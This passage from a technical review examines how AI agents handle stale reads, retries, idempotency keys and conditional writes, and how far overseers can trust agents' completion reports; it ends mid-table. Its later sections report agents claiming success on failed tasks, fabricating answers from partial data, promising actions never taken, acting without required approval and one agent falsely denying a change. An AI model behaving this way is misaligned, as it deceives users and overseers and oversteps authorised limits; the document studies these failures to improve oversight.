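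The version guard rejects the write after any change to the record, including changes that don't matter. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, a separate project from CoAgent, illustrate this with an agent that prepares an £80 refund when its limit is £100. While the agent waits for approval, any of the following could happen:

| Change during the wait | Is the refund still justified? |
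|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | yes |
| The limit falls to £90 | yes |
| The limit falls to £50 | no |
| Another worker issues the refund | no |

Each change alters a version number, but only the last two should stop the refund. The ATR system records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks those affected by a change. The researchers tested it on 15 scripted cases, repeated thousands of times. Replanning after every version change prevented all the unsafe actions but discarded every plan that was still valid. ATR prevented the same unsafe actions without discarding any valid plans. No language model took part, and developers wrote all the conditions, so the test doesn't show whether a model could identify the right ones.

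### What ShiftGuard measured

Zheng and colleagues introduced a test system called ShiftGuard in September 2026 and later extended it to run on a PostgreSQL database. It covers sixteen operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role. ShiftGuard pairs harmful changes with harmless ones, so a method can't do well by blocking or allowing everything.

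For the snapshot, one of the sixteen operations, the global guard blocks a write if anything in the system has changed.

| Change before the write | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | block | block | block |
| An audit counter in its record goes up | block | block | allow |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere | block | allow | allow |

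The main test put each method through 3,520 scripted trials. A harmful change occurred in 1,600, a harmless change in another 1,600, and no change in the remaining 320. The test forced each change into the gap where it would do the most damage.

| Method | Harmful changes followed by an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked a safe write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct write | 100% | 0% |
| Separate preflight check, then write | 100% | 0% |
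| Global guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

Direct writes were unsafe in 45.5% of all trials, the same share that had a harmful change. A preflight check, which reads the record again and then writes without a condition, had the same rate because each change came just after the check. The version guard allowed a fifth of the harmless changes because they didn't touch the record it checked.

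In a second set of tests, changes came at random times, and a short pause simulated the model's thinking time. In the worst case, with sixteen programs making changes and a pause of 0.3 seconds, 66% of direct writes were unsafe. With the preflight check, the unsafe share never exceeded 0.2%, because ordinary code ran the check after the pause and usually finished both the check and the write within a millisecond. If the model itself rereads the record and then decides whether to write, the gap between the check and the write is again several seconds.

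The version guard lets agents complete fewer attempts when many harmless changes occur. When 70% of the changes by the same sixteen programs were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts with the condition guard and 33.5% with the version guard. After a block, an agent can read the record again and retry, but on a busy record it may be blocked repeatedly.

If the decision is too complicated for a single condition, the harness can lock the record, read it, check it in ordinary code, write the change and release the lock. Zheng and colleagues found no unsafe writes and no unnecessary blocks with this method either. It took a median of about half a millisecond, compared with 0.19 milliseconds for the condition guard. Other programs wait only while the code runs, not while the model generates its output.

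### Who supplies the version number

A version guard needs the version number that the agent saw when it made its decision. The model can include that number in its request, or the harness can record it during the read and add it to the write. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods using 3,456 requests that three models had already produced, so that only the source of the number differed.

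When the model supplied the version, 4.9% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. When the harness supplied it, none did. A wrong number can defeat the guard as follows:

```
agent    reads the snapshot → passed, version 17
model    requests promotion "if the version is 18"
clerk    marks the snapshot as failed → version 18
system   compares 18 with 18 → allows the promotion
```

Of the three models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, only Phi-4-mini made unsafe writes. Its unsafe rate was 14.7%, and it gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. In a separate run, Llama-3.2-3B had a similar unsafe rate of 14.8%. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, had rates of 1.1% or less.

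The tests used only open models, mostly small ones, in compressed form, so the results are little evidence of how often a leading model would miscopy a version number. But the harness already has the correct number, so there is little reason to depend on the model's copy. Each request also included the model's stated confidence, which was almost useless for identifying unsafe writes because the model had no information that the record had changed.

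The harness has to keep the version number from the read that the model used. If it fetches the latest version number just before writing, the numbers will almost always match, even when the model based its decision on an older record.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition guard protects only against the hazards its condition covers. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that they had deliberately left out of the condition, with 20 trials of each, and the guard allowed the unsafe write every time.

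| Change after the agent's read | Condition guard | Version guard |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a role expires | allows | blocks |
| Somebody promotes a newer snapshot | allows | blocks |
| Another program starts replacing the same credential | allows | blocks |
| A new job starts using the file that the agent will delete | allows | allows |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | allows | allows |

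The version guard blocked three of the five hazards because those changes altered the record it was checking. It can therefore catch problems that the author of a condition didn't foresee. Neither method caught the other two, because those changes were in other tables. An agent can use both methods by treating a version change as a reason to reconsider its decision and then making the final write conditional on the facts that matter.

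Checking the other table may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues changed the delete command so that it would run only if no job was using the file. This worked when the new job had already been saved. But when another program was still saving the job as the deletion began, the database checked an earlier snapshot of its data, found no job and deleted the file in all 100 trials. They solved this by requiring both programs to lock the file's record first. The deletion then waited until the job was saved, and its check found the job. Every program that adds such jobs has to follow the same rule, so the agent's harness can't protect the file alone.

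A condition stored in a separate system is harder to handle. Zheng and colleagues also tested a method that requested permission from an authorisation service and then made a conditional write whose condition didn't include that permission. In 9.1% of the trials, somebody withdrew the permission between the two steps and the unsafe write went ahead. In the refund example, lowering the limit in a policy system doesn't change the order's version, so a guard that checks only that version would still allow the refund.

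Lyu, Ren and colleagues suggest checking the policy's version in the same transaction as the order, or having the policy system reserve the permission until the refund is complete. If neither is possible, they recommend refusing actions that can't be reversed. An agent that goes ahead with a reversible action can report that it had permission when it checked, but not that it still had permission when it acted.

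### What models do after a blocked write

A guard that blocks a write has to return some explanation to the model, and its wording affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on 1,839 blocked writes that would have been unsafe to repeat:

| Information returned after the block | Models that tried the write again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a reading from a replica | 48.2% |
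| The version changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Replacing the replica's reading with the current state nearly halved the number of attempts, and telling the model that a condition had failed reduced it much further. Llama-3.2-3B tried again after 96.5% of blocked attempts with the least informative message and after 4.6% with the most informative one. The guard can still block a repeated attempt, whatever the message. If the harness instead fetches the new version number and resubmits the same request automatically, it removes the protection the version guard was supposed to provide.

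## Experiments with agents that check before retrying

An agent can conclude that its request changed nothing if a guard blocked the write, but not if the request timed out. If the agent asks a service to send a welcome message and gets no reply, the service may have sent the message, may have failed, or may still be sending it. Asking again produces a second message in the first and third cases, while giving up may leave the customer without one.

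The usual advice is to check before retrying, and several experiments in 2026 tested how well that works for agents.

### When an agent has good grounds to retry

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for this decision. After a timeout, an agent may repeat a request if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The service guarantees that repeating the request will have no further effect.
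- In every history that fits the evidence, the original request has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

Suppose the agent looks for the welcome message and gets "not found", but the lookup may be out of date. The number of messages the customer ends up with depends on the hidden history:

| What the agent does next | Request failed | Request still running | Message sent, lookup out of date |
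|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats it without that key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stops and reports the result as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under this rule, repeating the request without the key is a mistake even when it happens to work, because the agent has the same evidence in all three histories and repeating the request creates a duplicate in two of them.

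### How idempotency keys work

When a client sends an idempotency key with a request, the service stores the key together with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't do the work again:

```
agent    requests a £40 charge, key k-81 → timeout     (the service made the charge)
agent    requests a £40 charge, key k-81 → success     (the service returns the stored result)
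```

The agent doesn't need to find out whether its first attempt worked, but it has to send the key with that attempt. Adding a key to the second request can't protect a first request that was sent without one.

The protection also has limits that depend on the service. According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe compares each repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. An agent that resumes a failed job two days later could therefore charge a customer twice, even if it sends the original key. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to send such keys over the web, but each service still has to support them.

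### A wrapper that checks first

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code around an agent's tool calls. The researchers built a simulated set of tools and made them fail at random in four ways:

| Fault | What happens | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | the service has the request, but its reply never arrives | 5% | 20% | 35% |
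| Delayed visibility | the change succeeds, but a read returns the old state | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Partial success | only some of the changes take effect | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Conflict | somebody else has changed the data since the agent read it | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Delayed visibility is a stale read. The other three are different problems, although an agent may use a read-back to investigate them.

The agents had two tasks. In one, an agent had to create a customer record, set the customer's status to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record as recorded.

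The wrapper handles each tool call as follows:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply reports success or a definite failure, it accepts that result.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, such as a timeout, it waits and then checks the postcondition with a read.
4. If the check returns "true", it reports success. If the check returns "false", it sends the request again with the same key. If the check returns "unknown", it goes back to step 2 without sending anything.
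5. When it reaches its limit on attempts, it reports failure.

The check has to cover the whole postcondition. For the invoice, it tests whether the row exists with the right invoice number and amount, because a partly completed write could leave the amount missing.

All the agents ran on one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, or 300 runs in total. They allowed one retry per operation.

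| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates: blind retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Task success: blind retry | Task success: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

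At the highest fault level, the number of runs with duplicates fell from 18 out of 25 to 5 in the customer task, and from 19 to 5 in the invoice task. These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. For the customer task at the low and medium levels, the reductions narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

However, the comparison is biased in the wrapper's favour, because the researchers instructed the other agent to retry without checking and not to use idempotency keys. The results therefore don't show how much the wrapper improves on an agent that uses its own judgment. The main test also can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of sending keys, because the wrapper does both.

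A separate test compared three methods on the customer task at the medium fault level:

| Method | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the check returns "false" | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying. The researchers suggest that this is because every retry can create a duplicate or a new fault. A simpler explanation may be that retries were rarely needed in this test. The success and duplicate rates add up to about 100% for each method, which suggests that runs failed because of duplicates and almost never because an action was left undone. With a service that often drops requests, an agent that never retried would leave much of its work unfinished.

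### Weaknesses in the wrapper's design

The wrapper checks the postcondition only after an ambiguous reply. The researchers point out that a service may return a success code after making only some of the requested changes. The wrapper accepts that code without checking, so it can miss the partial writes that the check was supposed to detect.

A stale read is a problem at step 4. If the check queries a replica that hasn't yet received the write, it may return "false", and the wrapper sends the request again. The check should return "unknown", since a missing change can be weak evidence of failure, but it can do so only if its author knows that the read may lag. The repeated request is harmless if the service honours the key, but creates a duplicate if the service ignores keys. The researchers acknowledge that the wrapper "cannot eliminate failures when the verifier itself observes outdated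 or incomplete state". They don't break down the duplicates by fault, so readers can't tell how many came from stale reads.

The wrapper also reports an "unknown" result as "failure" when it runs out of attempts. With a limit of one, the algorithm as printed reports failure after a single inconclusive check. It even reports failure after resending a request, because the loop ends before it reads the new reply. The software used in the experiment may behave differently. Either way, the wrapper hides uncertain states from the model, which may respond to a reported failure by starting the action again.

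The idempotency key has a weakness of its own. The wrapper computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the details of the request and a time window. With one-minute windows, for example:

```
12:00:50   agent sends a welcome message, key for window 12:00 → timeout
12:01:05   agent sends it again, key for window 12:01 → the service treats it as new
```

A retry inside the wrapper can avoid this by reusing the existing key. But if the model repeats the whole tool call, the wrapper computes the key again. With one-minute windows and a repeat 15 seconds later, the two requests fall in different windows 25% of the time. The opposite error can occur if an agent deliberately makes two identical purchases within the same minute, because both get the same key and the service ignores the second.

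A random key avoids both errors if the harness creates one for each intended action, saves it before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry.

### Lagging reads in a larger test

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested the effect of lagging reads. Nine models worked with six simulated services on tasks such as announcing a software release and billing customers. A ledger recorded every change, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agents' reports. Some of the services' read tools always returned current data, while others lagged by two or three minutes, as their descriptions stated.

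In one set of runs, the service carried out a write but its reply was lost. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the write in 0.5% of these runs because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

In 947 runs, a reply got lost and the agent checked before doing anything else. Duplicates followed in 13.4% of these runs when reads lagged and 0.8% when reads were current. Although the services were simulated, this is direct experimental evidence that stale reads can mislead agents. Accurate documentation also helped. When Li removed the statements about delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of runs.

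### Writes that arrive after the check

Even a current read can mislead an agent if the original request is still in progress. In another set of runs, Li made the service carry out each write 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The six leading models duplicated the write in 56% of these runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and published again. The list was correct at that moment, but the original post appeared later.

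In 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, and every one of these ended with a duplicate. Nearly all involved lagging reads, where the agents waited for the lag stated in the documentation but made no allowance for a request still in progress. With a lag of 120 seconds, the sequence might be:

```
0 s      agent sends an email → timeout
90 s     the service sends the email
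120 s    agent checks the Sent folder → nothing
         agent sends the email again
210 s    the first email becomes visible in the folder
```

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem if a service doesn't accept keys and has no limit on how long a request can stay in progress. The proof compares a history in which the service never acts on the request with one in which it acts very late. Until the late write becomes visible, every read returns the same result in both. If the agent always completes its task within an hour, it has to resend the request within that hour in the first history. It will do the same in the second, because it has seen the same results, and the late original will then create a duplicate.

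If requests are known to finish within Δ seconds and reads to lag by at most λ seconds, a read made Δ + λ seconds after the request shows whether the change was made. If the change is missing, a three-valued check can return "unknown" before that time and "false" from then on.

Li measured how well waiting works, using the original 90-second delay and then delays that varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows how often the agent completed its task without a duplicate:

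| Method | 90-second delay | Varying delay | Average time per run with varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every write accepts a key, and the harness adds missing keys | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

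Waiting works better when the delay is short and known. When delays are long and unpredictable, keys prevent more duplicates and take much less time.

### When a check discourages a better choice

Li also rebuilt the wrapper that checks before retrying and tried it with four newer models. For GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of runs completed without a duplicate changed by no more than one percentage point. These models already checked on their own, and the wrapper's check, like theirs, couldn't detect requests still in progress. The weakest of the four, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, improved from 59% to 62%.

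A more elaborate wrapper did better with the weakest model but worse with GPT-6 Sol. It told the model that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3% of the runs with late writes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

Having no way to check could even be an advantage. Across several kinds of fault, the leading models duplicated 13% of writes that they couldn't read back, compared with 28% of writes without keys that they could read back with current reads and 31% with lagging reads. Without a read tool, they asked the operator in 87% of runs. The simulated operator always had the right answer, which a real one may not. Still, an agent that gets an inconclusive read-back should seriously consider asking for help instead of retrying.

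### Keeping the right key

When Li let agents attach a key to any write, they did so in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs with late writes, 432 retries reused the original key, and none created a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries created a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created duplicates.

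Liu and colleagues found that small changes in wording can also lead a model to the wrong key. They told GPT-5.6 Luna that a request had timed out and that a possibly stale lookup had returned "not found". The prompt included the original key, explained that a different key would give no protection, and in some versions also displayed a second, invalid key. The label on that key changed the model's choice:

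| Label on the invalid key | Reused the original key | Retried without protection | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the original key every time. All three models had their reasoning turned off, so the result may not apply to models that reason before choosing. The agents couldn't make further reads, so the test covers only decisions about a possibly stale read. As with the version numbers that Zheng and colleagues studied, the harness can avoid the problem by storing the key and attaching it to each retry.

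### Bad data that arrives without an error

A stale read normally looks like any other successful read. Two other studies tested how agents handle bad data in the expected format. Neither set out to test stale reads, but their results suggest which safeguards might detect them.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They introduced nine faults: timeouts, network errors, locked databases, missing files, denied permissions, missing logins, failed commands, malformed output and partial results. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. Over 2,100 runs, the results were:

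| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Reported a problem or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Agents fabricated answers most often when they received partial results, in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Locked databases, which produce a clear error, led to fabrication in only 6.1% of runs.

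A follow-up test kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. Of these, the empty result most resembles a "not found" from a lagging replica, though the researchers did not design it as a test of read-backs.

The researchers then added a monitor, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched for mistakes after an error and ordinary code compared the final answer with the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the tools returned partial results, however, fabricated answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor acted only after an error, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results. The code also helped little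 in these runs, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. An answer based on a stale read would pass the same check.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) looked for signs of bad data in the results themselves. Their software learns rules from normal results, for example that a price is positive or that a status has one of a few values. If a result breaks a rule, the software passes it on unchanged with a warning that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the warning.

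Four models each attempted 80 tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes deliberately misleading results. The warnings raised completions from 35 of 320 attempts (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). Further tests with two DeepSeek models showed that the list of tools accounted for the gain. A warning without the list was no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised the completion rate by 11.4 percentage points. Naming the broken rule made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 18 points.

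The warnings helped mainly when the fault stopped agents from finishing. In another benchmark, AppWorld, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without the warnings. The software detected about 46% of faults based on real incidents in another company's agent system. It found 25 of 30 violations in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 errors inside plausible text.

Rules like these would miss many stale reads. If an agent has just set a customer's status to "active" and a replica returns the old value, "inactive", the rules wouldn't flag it because "inactive" is a normal status. To detect this, the software would have to compare the read with the agent's own write or with a version token. The list of tools may be easier to adapt. When a read-back doesn't show a change, the harness could point the agent to a strongly consistent read or a way to look up the request's status.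 None of these experiments tested such a list.

### Correct information and unsafe actions

An agent can also act wrongly when it has the correct state. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to archive unlocked log files in a small file system without touching locked ones. Events showed that a file's lock had switched, but not whether it was now on or off. The agent could always work this out from the history in its prompt. For example, a file that started unlocked was unlocked again after its lock switched twice.

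The researchers took 400 saved decision points for each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and varied the text just before the next command. They then counted how many attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 attempts | 21 of 52 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
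| The model's own reasoning about the situation | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

With the correct table, a smaller share of attempts broke the rule. But both models made more than twice as many attempts, so the number of violations rose for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B. The models often moved files that the table listed as locked. Their own reasoning helped much more than the table, probably because it covered what to do as well as which files were locked.

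This experiment tested outdated notes but contained no stale reads. In 75 cases, an earlier message from the agent correctly described a file as unlocked, and a new event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times when the old message was still in its prompt and 10 times when it wasn't. With fresh reasoning and the old message, it moved the file 21 times.

Larger models may do better, but a harness can protect the file even if the model misreads a correct table. It can implement the move as a conditional write that succeeds only if the file is unlocked.

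## Agents' own checks as evidence for an overseer

When a harness allows a file to be moved only if it is unlocked, the file system checks whether it is. For much of an agent's work, however, an overseer has only the agent's report. An overseer here is any person or program that relies on that report, such as a manager who closes a ticket or a harness that stops the model once it says a task is finished.

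Under the possible-histories test, the overseer can validly conclude less than the agent can, because an overseer who gets the message "I checked, and the customer is active" also has to consider histories in which the agent checked the wrong thing, misread the answer or never checked.

### How often completion reports are wrong

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the traveller that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

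Microsoft built the test system ThinkingBox to detect such cases. Every run starts with a fresh copy of known records, which the agent can change only through the tools it has for the task. After the run, ThinkingBox retrieves the records through functions hidden from the agent and compares them with the expected result. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempts every task 20 times.

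Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports on 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67.24% of the failed runs, the agent signalled that it had finished, had made at least one call that changes records, and had received no explicit error from its last tool call. Somebody who looked only for these signs would have thought the run was complete. The records showed otherwise:

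| What the records showed | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The final database differed from the expected one | 98.95% |
| A field had the wrong value | 77.61% |
| The agent had made a change that nobody asked for | 43.30% |
| A required change was missing | 25.36% |

About 34% of all runs succeeded. Even if every successful run showed the same three signs, only 44% of the runs that looked complete succeeded, so the signs were weak evidence of success.

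The 67.24% is not a rate of false claims, because an agent that honestly explained why it couldn't help could end its run in the same way. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), 477 of the benchmark's 507 tasks are graded on the records alone, so an agent can pass while misdescribing its work to the user.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined agents' closing messages using 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed according to the benchmark's records. A program sorted the failed runs by the wording of the last message, and a human reviewer agreed with its label in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

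| Task area | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted a problem or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Advani calls the cases in the third column "false success". Their share of a model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before answering, but it often used that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

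The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer there can check whether the agent's changes worked. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only area with such a customer and had just 15 false successes.

Neither study gives separate rates for agents that read back their changes before reporting. Their rates therefore apply to completion reports in general, and an agent that checks carefully may do much better.

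### What a reported pass is worth

A reported pass is evidence of finished work only to the extent that an agent is more likely to report one when the work is done than when it isn't. Advani found an extreme case in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps and record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" regardless of the outcome, so an overseer could have learned from the record only that the agent had stopped.

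Let d be the share of tasks that the agent really completes, p the share of completed tasks that it reports as passing, and q the share of uncompleted tasks that it reports as passing, or the false-pass rate. Then:

```
chance that the work is done, given a pass = d × p / (d × p + (1 − d) × q)
```

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and completes 800. It reports a pass for 95% of the completed tasks, which is 760. If it also reports a pass for 30% of the other 200, there are 60 false passes. The overseer sees 820 passes, of which 760 are correct, so the overseer can be 93% confident in each. With a false-pass rate of 2%, there are four false passes and the confidence rises to 99.5%.

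Advani's figures are close to the first of these cases. The agents completed 82% of the tasks and claimed success in 36% of the failures. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 93% of the claims were true. The share is 88% for airline and retail tasks together and 99.6% for telecom tasks. An overseer who applied the overall figure to a retail agent would trust its claims too much.

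The same report is worth less when the tasks are harder. With 95% of completed tasks passing, as before, the overseer's confidence after a pass is:

| Tasks the agent completes | False-pass rate 95% | False-pass rate 30% | False-pass rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 92% |

An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. On ThinkingBox's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts. It passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. According to Li and colleagues, it failed another 106 on all 20, so any report of success on those tasks was false.

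### When an agent reports too little

Reports of failure can be wrong too. In the example with the 30% false-pass rate, the agent reports 180 failures, but 40 of those tasks were complete. An overseer who orders all 180 redone may cause up to 40 duplicates.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, measured errors in both directions. They told agents on tau2-bench to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or finished. They then compared each tag with the benchmark's own record of the task. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out. Among the others, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task:

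| Model | Correct before acting | Correct when partly done | Correct when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their replies in extra formatting, and the table shows their results after the researchers removed that formatting. A harness that accepted only the exact format would have found no valid tags in GPT-6 Astra's replies.

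Five models' tags were least accurate when a task was partly done. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong tags at that stage were for an earlier stage, and the rest marked the task as finished too soon. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, did not tag a partly done task as finished at any of 726 points, but it used an earlier tag at more than half of the points where the task was complete. Its "finished" tag was therefore strong evidence that the work was done, but any other tag was only weak evidence that work remained.

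Many harnesses stop when the model signals that it is done. In one run described by Wang and colleagues, an agent was repairing a customer's internet connection, and the task required a speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The model called the function that ends the task when the speed had reached 27.5, and the harness stopped. Wang and colleagues recommend that harnesses not rely on the model's reports alone to control a task.

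### Correct results reached improperly

A report that the work is done can be true and still mislead an overseer who assumes the agent followed the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such a case a "corrupt success", in which the benchmark records a success but the agent broke a policy, misinformed the customer or claimed to have done something it hadn't.

Cao and colleagues ran three models on airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with four attempts at each task. They then used GPT-5 as a judge to look for six kinds of violation.

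| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: without a violation | Airline: all successes | Airline: without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and task area. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95%, but this couldn't reveal violations the judge had missed. The rates also weight all violations equally, so a misstated rule counts as much as a forbidden refund.

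In the airline cases, mismatches between what the agent claimed and what it did accounted for 18.9% of GPT-5's violations, 14.7% of Mistral-Large-3's and 2.2% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's. After customers agreed to an action, GPT-5 repeatedly told them it would carry it out and then never made the tool call.

The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an unchecked plan and had it carry out 200 tasks involving several tool calls. It reached the right result in 94% of the tasks, but every call was valid in only 47%. A rejected call may do no harm, but an overseer who needs to know what else the agent tried has to look at the log of calls as well as the records.

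### Four sources of a false pass

An agent may report that its change passed its own check even though the work isn't done. The error can come from what the agent read, the condition it tested, how it interpreted the result or how it reported it.

A stale read usually makes finished work look unfinished, because the new value is missing. But it can cause a false pass when the agent is checking that something is gone, as with the "not found" answers from EC2, or when someone has already reversed the agent's change and the replica still shows it. A partial read can also cause a false pass. For example, an agent that lists only the first page of a folder may wrongly conclude that it has deleted every old file.

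If an agent checks the wrong condition, the result can be current and complete without settling the question. For example, an agent may confirm that a deleted API key is gone from the list of active keys while some servers still accept it. In an example from Microsoft, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. If it had read the booking back, it would have found the deluxe room the traveller asked for. ThinkingBox detected the error because whoever wrote the expected result knew the policy.

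A model can also misread a correct result, as the Gemini CLI agent said it did with the output of its move commands. *Aegis* (2025) found that, among the tasks GPT-4.1 failed, it misused information from earlier tool results in 25% of airline tasks, 67% of retail tasks and 33% of customer-management tasks. Errors in logic or arithmetic were a common cause. The model could consistently perform the same operations correctly, so *Aegis* attributes the errors to distracting material in its context. The agent that stopped at 27.5 megabits per second may have misjudged the number or checked it against a lower threshold than the task required.

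Finally, the report itself may be false, either because the agent didn't make the check or because the check gave a different result. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied a change it had made. Whether the agent was confused or deceptive, its denial was worthless to an overseer as evidence.

### Who runs the check, and on what data

The overseer can have the harness run the check, ask another model to do it, or send the check through a different data path. A data path is the route by which the answer reaches the checker, such as a particular replica or cache. These options remove different errors:

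| Source of the false pass | The harness runs the check | Another model runs the check | The check uses another data path |
|---|---|---|---|
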